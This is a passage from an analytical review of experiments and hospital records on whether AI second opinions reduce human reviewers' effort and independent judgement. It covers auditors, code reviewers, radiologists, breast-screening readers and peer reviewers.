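The researchers predict that an auditor who lets generative AI do one task will be less motivated and will do worse on the next task, even if that task involves no AI. In the first planned experiment, junior auditors would assess loan losses, either by themselves or with a ChatGPT-like system doing most of the work. They would then answer questions about their motivation and take a short reasoning test. Both groups would spend the same amount of time on the loan task, so that those with AI wouldn't finish early.

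The second experiment, ideally with more senior auditors, would add a second task in which everyone assesses a different client's loan-loss estimate without AI. Software would record how long each auditor spent on each piece of information, and the researchers would count requests for further evidence and the problems each auditor noticed. Some problems would be obvious from a single document, while others would require connecting several facts, such as the type of property and price trends in its area. Before this task, half of the auditors would rank reasons for finding work rewarding in itself, to see whether that restored any lost motivation.

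This would show whether auditors looked less, asked for less or thought less deeply, which adjustments alone can't reveal. But the plan is for about 30 auditors in each of four groups. Comparing two groups of that size is likely to detect a difference only if it is at least 0.7 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for one short task with AI. A null result would therefore not rule out a moderate loss of effort. AI also does the work in this design instead of giving a second opinion on it, so the study would test whether habits carry over from one task to the next.

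### Code reviewers and the AI's list

At most software companies, before a programmer's change goes into the product, another programmer reads the new code and comments on any problems. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recorded over 50 hours of this work by 29 professional developers, who completed 72 reviews of short programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems across the programs, including logic errors, duplicated code and misleading documentation.

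A third of the reviews were entirely manual. For another third, the developer started from a review by GPT-4, then the model behind ChatGPT's paid version, and could delete, edit or add to its comments. For the rest, the developer started from a review that identified every planted problem. The researchers wrote that review themselves and used ChatGPT to reword it, but presented it as AI-generated.

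| | Manual | Started from GPT-4's review | Started from a review with every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the starting review | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Of those, problems the developer kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Median time | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept an average of 89% of what the AI reported. This is higher than the counts in the table imply, perhaps because developers kept nearly everything from the shorter lists.

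Final reviews were longer when developers started from GPT-4's review, but developers reported a median of 50% of the planted problems with or without it. The extra problems were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the planted problems averaged 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the others that GPT-4 raised. In one case, GPT-4 suggested adding comments to code that was already fairly clear. In another, it missed a serious bug in a program that was supposed to convert numbers to base 16 but used base 8.

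GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so developers added very few of their own. If they had kept those and found half of the rest, the share they found when working alone, they would have reported about 71%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's review first biased developers towards what it had found.

That is plausible, but overlap between human and AI errors could produce the same result. If GPT-4 mostly found the easier problems, which developers would have found anyway, developers would end up at about 50% without having searched any less. The experiment is also too small to exclude a substantial effect in either direction. The researchers estimate that GPT-4's help left the odds of reporting a planted problem almost unchanged, but the margin of error runs from half to twice the odds.

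The locations of developers' comments are better evidence that the AI directed their attention. Each review covered about as many lines of code with AI as without it, but developers with an AI review stayed close to the lines it had flagged, while those working alone tended to comment on different lines from one another. Developers commented on 484 different lines across all the manual reviews, compared with 371 when they started from GPT-4's review. A team that relies on several reviewers to notice different things would lose some of that variety if they all read the same AI review first. However, the software logged what developers did in the editor, not where they looked, so those with an AI review may have read the other lines and found nothing worth reporting.

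The AI didn't save time either. Reviews took longer with it on average, although the differences could be due to chance, and a few long sessions probably raised the averages. Some of the extra time went on reading and checking the AI's comments. Developers who started from the complete review spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote theirs from scratch.

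GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the reviews that started from a complete list of problems may be a better guide to current systems. Developers kept everything on that list and added between five and six problems of their own. This suggests that an excellent review didn't stop them from looking, at least while they couldn't know how good it was. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the human has finished.

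### Reviews upfront or on request

In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) tried another way to keep the AI from steering the reviewer. Working at WirelessCar, a Swedish maker of connected-car software, they had ten employees review two of the company's real code changes. An AI assistant began one review with a summary and a list of possible problems, while in the other it waited until the reviewer asked it something. The researchers designed the second version partly to avoid the effect that Tufano and colleagues had found.

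Most participants preferred to get the AI's review upfront, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. One said that a reviewer with 15 minutes had no chance of understanding two weeks of a colleague's work well enough to find the hard problems. Some preferred to ask questions as they went when they already knew the code or wanted full control of the review.

Reviewers most wanted the AI's opinion first on the code they knew least. This could be a problem, because they would also find it hardest to notice what the AI had missed in that code. One participant worried about getting "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and overlooking other things. Another would let the AI do most of the work on small, low-risk changes, a deliberate and perhaps sensible reduction in effort.

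Participants also saw ways the AI could improve a review. One thought it would help most with colleagues who "just skim through" and approve whatever they see. Even a short AI review might give such colleagues a reason to look at something. Another participant suggested reviewing the code alone first, then asking the AI whether there were any further issues.

This is evidence about what developers like and expect. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues relied on interviews and their own observations and did not measure whether either version changed how long people searched or what they found. The ten participants were also new to the assistant and used it while researchers watched.

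### When the AI is the author

Developers seem to spend longer reviewing code if they think an AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed four short files while an eye tracker followed their gaze. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-written. Some participants saw a given passage with the label, and others saw it without.

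The label made participants' eyes rest longer on a passage, by up to 60% for more complex code. On one 25-line passage, this added about 15 seconds. However, the jumps between resting points did not change in length, and the researchers treat short jumps as a sign of close reading. They conclude that participants took longer but were no more thorough, although some participants said they had been. The label also showed the instructions the AI had supposedly received, and 14 participants used these in their review, so they may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the instructions.

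This experiment tests how people review code when they think an AI wrote it, not when an AI gives a second opinion, and the two situations could easily have opposite effects on effort. A reviewer who distrusts AI-written code has more reason to expect a flaw and keep looking, but she has less reason to do so if an AI has already checked the code and found nothing. Khojah and colleagues did not measure whether looking at the code for longer helped anyone find more bugs.

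### Why auditors dismiss the AI and programmers follow it

Some of the contrast between the professions comes from how researchers designed the experiments. Commerford and colleagues compared an AI with a human specialist, while Tufano and colleagues compared an AI with no help at all. Auditors who heard from the AI still proposed adjustments of $11 million to $20 million to an estimate the client wanted to leave alone, so they gave its advice some weight. Programmers might have followed a list from a colleague even more closely than one from an AI. In an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, which Tufano and colleagues describe, seeing existing review comments helped people find certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked.

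There are probably real differences too. A programmer can often check a comment on a line of code in a minute or two, and if it is right, she has good reason to keep it. An auditor can't verify an estimate of loan losses that quickly, so she has to decide how far to trust its source. Agreeing with the AI is also harder for an auditor, who then has to confront a client who wants no adjustment, than for a programmer, who can keep a comment and leave the author of the code to deal with it. Both groups may simply have chosen the response that caused them less trouble.

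If that is right, programmers would also dismiss an AI when agreeing with it meant a lot of work. One of the WirelessCar developers said this happens when automatic checks raise too many false alarms and people stop reading the warnings, so they miss the real problems. Auditors might follow an AI if they could easily verify its objections, as the managers who received a thorough explanation perhaps did.

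In the audit experiments that compared human and AI advice, the advice always contradicted the client's figure. In a real audit, AI advice would presumably support most of the client's figures. An auditor who dismisses the AI's advice on one estimate might still test the other fifty less carefully because the AI's advice supported them.

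## Experiments that change order, disagreement or accountability

Most of the experiments so far compared people who had an AI's judgement with people who had none. They show what happened under one arrangement, but not which part of it was responsible. To find that out, researchers have to vary one thing at a time: when the reviewer sees the AI's answer, whether a disagreement is revealed, or what the reviewer is accountable for. Few studies isolate one of these factors, and fewer still measure effort. The increases in effort they have found are small, and the results are better evidence of whose judgement people follow than of how hard they look.

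### Answering before seeing the AI

A hospital that wants its radiologists to think independently can make them record a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* with eight radiologists reading prostate MRI scans, which even experienced readers find difficult. In the first session, each radiologist diagnosed 75 patients, saw whether the AI had found a significant cancer and where, and could then change the diagnosis. At least 30 days later, the same radiologists read 100 scans, 50 of them from the first session, with the AI's answer visible from the start.

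| Results for the 50 shared scans | Own diagnosis, before seeing the AI | Final diagnosis, after seeing the AI | AI shown from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per patient | 123 seconds | 145 seconds in total | 116 seconds |
| Right diagnoses | 62.5% | 65.7% | 64.7% |

Radiologists took about 29 seconds longer per patient when they made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer than when they saw it at the start. They spent roughly 22 of those seconds after making their diagnosis, looking at the AI's answer and deciding what to do about it. The other seven could easily be due to chance. So when radiologists saw the AI's answer at the start, they spent about as long on each patient as they otherwise spent forming their own opinion, although some of that time must have gone on the AI's output.

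The later session differed in more than order. Before it, the researchers showed each radiologist how accurate she and the AI had been and how often she had been right to change her mind, then quizzed her to make sure she had read it. The radiologists had also practiced with the program and already seen half of the scans. Practice greatly sped up the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, so it could hide an effect of this size or create the appearance of one.

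The experiment also had no true baseline, because the radiologists knew when they made their own diagnoses that the AI's answer was coming. If that knowledge made them hurry or take more care, the experiment could not have detected it.

Order may have had more effect on how readily people changed their minds. In the first session, the AI contradicted the radiologists' own diagnosis for 30% of the 75 patients, and they switched in only a fifth of those cases. Judging from the accuracy figures, about three in four of these switches were improvements. When the radiologists overruled the AI, they were right 44% of the time, so switching more often would have made them more accurate. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, cites supporting evidence from an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, in which people adopted an algorithm's advice more often if they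 received it before forming their own view.

Answering first therefore preserves a reviewer's judgement, whether it is right or wrong. This may be most useful when several people's answers are combined. In the answer-first session, a majority vote of the eight radiologists' final diagnoses was right for 73.3% of patients, compared with 69.3% for the AI and 66.2% for the average radiologist. When they saw the AI from the start, the vote was right for 75.0% and the AI for 76.0%. If seeing the AI first leads people to make the same mistakes, a vote will correct fewer of them. Code reviewers' comments similarly clustered around the lines that GPT-4 had flagged. But the two radiology sessions used partly different scans, and hospitals are unlikely to pay eight radiologists to read each scan.

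### Hiding one human reader's verdict from another

Breast screening services have long faced the same choice about whether a second human reader should see the first reader's opinion. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used the records of 1.1 million women screened at 43 English centres. The reading software's blind setting replaced the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered". Second readers worked blind for about a third of the women.

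Seeing the first reader's opinion apparently influenced second readers only when that opinion was to recall the woman. Among women attending their first screening whom the first reader wanted to recall, second readers who could see that opinion agreed about 75% of the time, compared with 70% for those who couldn't. If the first reader had passed the mammogram, second readers recalled the woman 2.3% of the time whether or not they could see the opinion. This is mildly encouraging, because the main worry with AI is that readers will relax after an all-clear. However, even the readers who couldn't see the first opinion knew that somebody else had already looked, so the comparison can't show how that knowledge affected them.

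When second readers could not see the first reader's opinion, slightly fewer women were recalled after arbitration (3.96% instead of 4.16%), with no clear difference in cancers found. Blinding was not randomly assigned. First readers, who had no earlier opinion to see, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, so some of the difference must come from the centres themselves. The difference in recall was similar at six centres that used both settings.

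Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch study with a larger effect, in which blinded pairs caught 83% of cancers and unblinded pairs 76%, but women in the blinded group also had more benign biopsies. The Dutch service did not arbitrate disagreements, so an extra recall by an independent second reader was perhaps more likely to stand.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading of digital screening mammograms* reports results for 99,013 women. The first reader recalled 2,928 of them and found 616 cancers. The blinded second reader recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. A second reader who repeated the first reader's verdicts would have missed all 82.

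People also seem to copy some colleagues more than others. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied readers in Scotland, where the second reader could choose to look up the first opinion. Second readers agreed more with colleagues who were more experienced than they were. For four of the 11 readers, agreement with the same partners depended on who had gone first. Two people working independently should agree equally often in either order, so this is hard to explain unless the first opinion influenced the second. An AI with a good reputation might influence readers as much as a senior colleague does, especially if they are new recruits.

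None of these screening studies measured time or gaze. A second reader who agrees more often after seeing a colleague's verdict may have studied the image just as closely.

### Reconsidering after a disagreement

To find out whether disagreement itself raises effort, researchers would need to record a reviewer's answer, have the AI agree or disagree, and compare how much she re-examines the item in each case. Chen and colleagues had the right set-up but reported only the average time. Their radiologists took an extra 22 seconds per patient, and the AI disagreed with them in three in ten cases. If all the extra time went to those cases, they reconsidered each one for more than a minute. If it was spread evenly across all cases, they probably spent much of it reading the AI's output.

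Better timings come from an experiment on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 Americans to identify objects in 50 blurred pictures, using 16 categories. Workers answered each picture before seeing the AI's answer. If the two matched, the software went on to the next picture; otherwise, the worker could keep her answer or switch.

Workers in the comparison group spent about 21 seconds on their first answer and another ten each time the AI disagreed. It disagreed on nearly half of the pictures, which added about five seconds per picture on average. Workers spent this extra time reconsidering, but there is nothing to compare it with, since they could not reconsider when the AI agreed.

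These workers switched in 64% of disagreements, compared with 20% for the radiologists. Both groups had committed to an answer first, so order can't explain the gap. The workers had better reason to switch. Their first answers were right only 55% of the time and they knew the AI was right 85% of the time, whereas the radiologists were nearly as accurate as their AI.

### Criticising a peer review

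The largest randomised trial in which an AI challenged people's finished work took place at ICLR, a machine-learning conference where researchers review one another's papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews to receive comments from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. Reviewers received the comments about an hour after submitting their reviews and could ignore them. Most were requests to make a vague criticism more specific. The system gave no verdict on the paper, so its comments were a looser kind of disagreement than an AI contradicting a diagnosis.

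Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group, so the feedback made some people do more. But across everyone selected for feedback, reviews grew by only 14 words more than in the control group. People who revised after receiving feedback added an average of 80 words, but they were a self-selected group who tended to have submitted early and may have been more conscientious to begin with.

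Whether the longer reviews were better is much less certain. Two AI researchers compared original and revised versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, they compared only 100 pairs, all from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received. They saw no revisions from the control group, so we don't know how often they would have preferred reviews that people had revised unprompted. Thakkar and colleagues also cite evidence that people who rate peer reviews tend to favour longer ones.

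Two of the published examples show why word counts are a poor measure of effort. One reviewer had objected to a mathematical assumption, and the system asked why it was a problem. The reviewer then cited two earlier papers that had avoided the assumption, including the relevant appendix in one of them. Another reviewer had complained that a paper covered too few visual tasks. The system suggested two questions for the paper's authors, and the reviewer added both word for word. Both reviews got longer, but copying two questions takes almost no work.

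Reviewers selected for feedback also wrote replies to the authors that were about 5.5% (six words) longer. But the authors' responses to them were already 48 words longer on average than those in the control group, so these reviewers had more to reply to. The trial didn't test whether reviewers found more real errors in the papers, which would be the best evidence that they had read them more carefully. It also didn't isolate the effect of disagreement, because the conference's organisers could see the feedback too, and some reviewers may have revised their reviews for that reason.

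### Having to answer for the result

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known test of accountability and automation bias in 2000. An earlier experiment, described in Skitka's *Automation*, shows the problem they were trying to solve. In a simulated flight task, 40 students had a computer aid that warned them about events and 40 did not. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to mention, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though they knew their other instruments were always right. Both groups thought they had tried equally hard.

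In the 2000 experiment, people made fewer errors of this kind when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that such accountability lowered automation bias, but that greater proficiency with AI doesn't reliably do so. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, describes errors as a critical measure in this research. Fewer errors suggest more checking, but people may instead have checked the same amount and trusted their instruments more.

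A smaller experiment, reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave a similar result. In it, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the 60% aid made more errors than those with the 80% aid, unless the researchers held them accountable.

In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a simulated flight. Professional pilots presumably already feel accountable at work, which leaves an experimenter little to add. The researchers then examined how accountable the pilots said they felt. This is weaker evidence, because careful pilots may feel more accountable without that feeling making them careful.

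There is little evidence on effort. Wilkins had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with an AI partner, telling half to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that nobody was collecting data. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, apparently about the same experiment, reports that people who expected to justify their strategy took more time. The two groups' ratings of the task's difficulty did not differ reliably, and the AI played the game with participants rather than giving a second opinion on their judgments.

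Telling people that they are responsible seems to do little. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some read that the decision was their responsibility, some read that the system could make errors, and others received only general information. The reminder didn't increase the time people spent, their clicks or the number of pages they opened. The warning increased some of these measures but didn't lead to better choices. However, Wilkins points out that being responsible is different from being accountable, and nobody in this comparison faced a person who would ask for an explanation.

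Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the wider research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. According to Wilkins's summary of the review, accountability helps most when people learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said that for accountability to help, people must respect the audience and must not feel under pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

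The reasoning behind these conditions is that people try to save effort. If they know what the audience wants to hear, the easiest course is to say it. Otherwise, they have to anticipate objections and prepare for them, which makes them think harder about both sides.

AI second opinions often fail to meet these conditions. A reviewer who has seen the AI's answer knows one position she could safely take, and she may believe her employer bought the system to be used. Answer-first review hides the AI's answer until she has given her own, but it gives her an earlier answer to defend if the two differ. That may be one reason the prostate radiologists rarely changed their answers, although nobody held them to account in the experiment.

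### When following the AI looks bad

Almog's Upwork experiment tested what happens when an evaluator can see how much a worker relies on AI. Every worker knew that a human resources specialist would score them and that better scores could lead to another job at double the pay. The specialist saw how accurate each worker's final answers were and, for two-thirds of the workers, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

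Almog also ran a version with 220 people on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. Everyone joined a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half knew that the researcher would also review their use of the AI during the call, though this could not affect their pay.

| | Upwork: use of AI hidden | Upwork: use of AI visible | Prolific: use of AI not discussed | Prolific: use of AI discussed |
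|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on first answer | 21.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 14.5 seconds | 15.9 seconds |
| Right first answers | 55.3% | 56.1% | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all pictures | 30.5% | 26.2% | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Right final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% | 80.9% | 78.2% |

People relied on the AI less when someone would see them relying on it, and they made more mistakes as a result. Workers on Upwork did not become better at telling good suggestions from bad, and their accuracy fell by about as much as Almog would expect if they had ignored a random 14% of the suggestions they would otherwise have accepted.

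The times are more relevant to effort. Both increased by about 10% on the same task, although neither increase is conventionally significant (the one on Upwork comes close). Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives an increase of about 1.8 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 3.4. This is decent evidence that people looked a little longer when their use of the AI was visible. Because everyone had the AI, it does not show that they looked longer than they would have without it.

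The extra time did not improve first answers, but looking longer at a blurred picture may not help. In the Prolific version, people who spent longer on a picture were slightly less likely to get it right. A radiologist who spends 10% longer searching a mammogram might benefit more.

Workers were reluctant to follow the AI even though they knew the specialist had been told to consider only how accurate they would be next time. Telling them that the specialist had been assured of their good record made no difference. They may have been right about how others would react, at least people like themselves. When Almog later had some of them evaluate other workers, with money at stake for picking accurate ones, they marked a worker down about as much for switching to the AI's answer three times as for getting one answer wrong.

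Almog's model expresses the choice as a threshold. Suppose the AI is right with probability κ, and a worker whose answer differs is confident in it with probability p. If she cares only about accuracy, she switches whenever p is below κ. If her evaluator also cares how often she follows the AI, she switches only when

p ≤ κ − λ

where λ is the penalty for one more switch, measured in units of accuracy. The AI in these experiments was right 85% of the time, and the workers who acted as evaluators put about 0.36 times as much weight on switching as on accuracy. With those values, the threshold falls to 0.49. A worker who is 60% sure of her answer would keep it, although the AI is considerably more likely to be right.

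The formula doesn't measure effort directly. But a worker who expects to keep her own answer more often has more reason to get it right, which fits the slightly longer times.

### When departing from the AI looks bad

An evaluator can also penalise people for overruling the AI, which makes λ negative. At λ = −0.1, the threshold rises to 0.95, so a reviewer who is 90% sure that the AI is wrong still follows it. Her own judgement now rarely affects the verdict, so she has less reason to spend time on it.

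In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and say whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. In three sessions, the radiologists heard results that they thought came from an AI. The researchers had made these up, and 12 were wrong. In one of these sessions, the radiologists believed that the hospital would keep the AI's result in the patient's file, where anyone could later see whether they had disagreed with it. In another, they believed that the result would be deleted.

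| AI's false result | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patient called abnormal: radiologists ordered a scan | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Patient with cancer called normal: radiologists ordered no scan | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Radiologists followed the AI's false alarms more often when they thought its result would stay on file (p = 0.03). They also followed it more often when it missed cancers, but that difference could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when its findings are on record. A radiologist who wrongly overrules a recorded warning will have a hard time explaining it in court, whereas one who follows a false alarm has only ordered an unnecessary scan.

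This is the most direct evidence that accountability can make people defer to an AI, and it is very weak. The analysis covers five radiologists who each read eight false alarms per session. That makes 40 readings, so a gap of 5.5 percentage points amounts to about two of them. The researchers excluded a sixth radiologist, who had guessed part of the purpose and had not noticed whether the result would be kept. Nobody faced a real lawsuit, which probably makes the effect smaller than it would be in a hospital. The researchers didn't record how long the radiologists looked, so we can't say whether those who deferred had also stopped searching.

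Other research gives this idea some support. Almog cites work by Alex Albright suggesting that algorithmic recommendations protect judges from blame when they make visible mistakes, and some of the auditors whose boss disliked scepticism favoured the client. In each case, people moved towards the judgement they could most easily defend. An employer who audits only the cases where staff overruled the AI would create the same incentive, perhaps unintentionally.

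### Evidence for each feature

In this table, "not measured" means researchers made the comparison but did not record that outcome. "No study found" means no one seems to have made the comparison.

| Feature | What researchers changed | Effect on effort | Effect on accuracy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Radiologists answered before seeing the AI, or saw it from the start (Chen and colleagues) | 29 seconds longer when answering first, mostly after seeing the AI | No reliable difference | Weak: eight radiologists, and feedback and practice changed too |
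| Order | Second human reader could or couldn't see the first verdict (Cooper and colleagues) | Not measured | Slightly fewer recalls when blind, no clear change in cancers found | Moderate: very large, but not randomised |
| Disagreement | AI contradicted or confirmed an answer already on record, with a chance to re-examine both | No study found | No study found | None |
| Disagreement | AI criticised a finished peer review, or did not (Thakkar and colleagues) | More revisions, 14 more words on average | Not measured across the whole group | Strong for revisions, weak for quality |
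| Accountability | People had to answer for their performance or explain their strategy | More time in one 40-person game | Fewer errors among students, no significant effect among pilots | Mixed: simulated tasks, often with small samples |
| Accountability | People read that they were responsible (Kupfer and colleagues) | No increase in time, clicks or pages | No improvement | Moderate: one experiment |
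| Accountability | Evaluator could see use of the AI (Almog, two experiments) | About 1.8 seconds more on first answers | 2.7 points lower in both | Strong for accuracy, modest for effort |
| Accountability | AI's result stayed on file or not (Bernstein and colleagues) | Not measured | More false alarms followed when kept | Very weak: five radiologists |

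## Records from hospitals and sport

Most of the experiments lasted hours or days, and their participants usually knew that no patient or client depended on their answers. Hospitals and sports leagues have records of people who worked with AI, or under its review, in their jobs for months or years, which is long enough to form habits. Their mistakes also had real consequences.

In these records, hardly anyone assigned the AI at random, so people who had it may have worked in different years or with different patients than people who didn't. The records also rarely show effort directly. A hospital's computer logs when a radiologist signs a report but not how she searched the scan, so we mostly infer her effort from her verdicts.

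### Blood clots in the lungs

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans taken in a large American hospital system between 2012 and 2024. Doctors ordered the scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs, and 389 radiologists signed the reports. The three largest sites installed the AI in 2019, and five others had installed it by July 2022.

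When the AI detects a possible clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. This barely counts as advice-first review. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after she had opened the scan, so she had often started to form her own view.

Radiologists agreed with the AI on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it didn't. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this to mean that radiologists accept an all-clear more readily than a flag. But these rates don't show that radiologists relied on the AI at all, because a similar gap would appear if they ignored it. Suppose 10% of patients have a clot and a radiologist always gets the right answer without looking at the AI. If the AI catches 88% of clots and wrongly flags 2% of the other patients, the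 two will agree on 83% of flagged scans and 99% of the rest.

The finding that speed remained stable is even less informative about effort. The researchers measured the time from a doctor's order to the diagnosis, which averaged 3.57 hours before the AI and 3.72 hours after, and most of that time is waiting. Radiologists typically signed a report about nine minutes after opening the scan, while the standard error of the change in total time was about four minutes. They could have cut their reading time by a third without causing a reliably detectable change in the total.

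The number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while the number of radiologists reading them fell from 309 to 187. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that radiologists became more productive, because fewer of them were sharing the scans and ten scans a month is a small part of a radiologist's work.

The software also logged whether radiologists hovered over the image that had triggered an alert. The group that did this least (for 8% of alerts) and the group that did it most (for 45%) each rejected about 19% of the AI's flags. The group in between (about 26%) rejected only 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who hovered least bypassed the AI, while those who hovered most examined its evidence and found faults. If so, the same rejection rate can result from very different amounts of checking. This explanation can't be confirmed from the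 log, which records every hover as one minute long, whether the radiologist glanced at the image or studied it.

### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags

In the first year of using the AI, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of its flags. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly stabilised. The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right or checked them less carefully, or the flags may have improved.

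Learning is plausible, but most radiologists had little experience to learn from. The median radiologist read about five of these scans a month, and the AI flagged roughly one in nine, or about seven a year. Follow-up scans gave radiologists some feedback. The published percentages imply that, after radiologists rejected the AI's flag, 26 patients had another scan within 30 days. In eight of those cases, the radiologist and the AI agreed that the later scan showed a clot. Some of these could have been new clots, but a radiologist who heard of such a case might well have taken the next flag more seriously.

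The AI itself may have improved. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the interface improved and the core functions stayed the same, but that doesn't rule out updates to the detection model. The AI could also have raised fewer false alarms because the hospitals scanned different patients.

Diagnosis rates help to test these explanations. If the AI had kept flagging about 11% of scans while radiologists went from accepting 70% of its flags to accepting 88%, they would have diagnosed clots in nearly two more scans per hundred, whether they had learned to trust the AI or stopped checking it. The rate actually rose only from 10.1% of scans before the AI to 10.3% after. Fewer false flags would fit these figures better, because radiologists could then reject fewer flags without diagnosing more clots. The test is rough, though, because the share of scans from emergency departments rose from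 56% to 75%, and such a large change in patients could have hidden a rise in diagnoses.

Throughout the five years, radiologists diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans that the AI had not flagged. This is the best sign in the record that they kept searching, since they would be expected to find fewer of the clots that the AI missed if they had begun to check less in general.

It is only an indirect sign, because some of those diagnoses may have been wrong. The percentages imply that 48 of these patients had another scan within 30 days, and that neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot on the new scan in 26 of them. Treatment may have dissolved the clot, or there may never have been one. Radiologists could also have searched unflagged scans as carefully as before but accepted the AI's flags with less thought.

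Turnover complicates all three explanations. The average radiologist appears in the records for only 1.7 years, so some of the fall may reflect new radiologists arriving rather than existing ones changing their minds. Radiologists at the 95th percentile of scepticism rejected about 65% of flags at first, 30% by year two and 50% by year five, though each radiologist had so few flags that these swings could be largely noise.

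Radiologists rejected 15.4% of the AI's flags on night shifts and 18.5% on day shifts. We would expect this pattern if tired people deferred to the AI more, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A general decline in checking seems the least likely of the three explanations, while less scrutiny of flagged scans remains quite possible.

### Breast screening in routine use

Several large studies have tested AI in working breast screening services, but the human readers' effort is mostly missing from the results.

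| Study | How the AI took part | Main result | Evidence on the human readers' effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Read separately from two radiologists | 4% more cancers than two radiologists found | No comparison with and without AI found |
| PRAIM, Germany | Tagged easy cases, and raised an alert after some normal verdicts | 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without AI | Reading times with AI only |
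| MASAI, Sweden | Gave risk scores and marked the riskier images | 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without AI | Number of readings, not time or search |

In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms, and suspicious cases went to a discussion. The result in the table comes from *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review. ScreenTrustCAD compared one radiologist plus the AI with two radiologists, using readings from the same examinations. If the AI's presence made a radiologist more or less careful, the change would affect both sides and largely cancel out. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar arrangement, in which the AI added its highest-risk cases to the discussion and radiologists couldn't see its results during their first reading. Its main outcomes were also cancers found and the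 accuracy of referrals.

PRAIM is the German study with the "normal" tags and safety-net alerts. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalled slightly fewer women.

The alerts led to 204 diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women. If radiologists had relaxed because they expected an alert, some of these would be cancers they would otherwise have found themselves, and the overall gain would be less than 0.8 per 1,000. The adjusted gain was 1.0 per 1,000, which suggests no such loss. But the unadjusted gain was only about 0.5, and the second radiologist might have caught some of the 204 anyway. This evidence is indirect and doesn't settle whether the alerts made radiologists less careful.

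MASAI has the strongest design because it is a randomised trial. It now also has results for interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. These are relevant to effort because readers overlooked some of them. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its test for showing AI was not appreciably worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and wrongly recalled the same share of healthy women in both groups. AI also cut the number of readings by 44%.

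If radiologists had become so careless that the AI couldn't make up for it, interval cancers should have risen. Their effort could still have fallen less sharply, with the AI more than making up for it.

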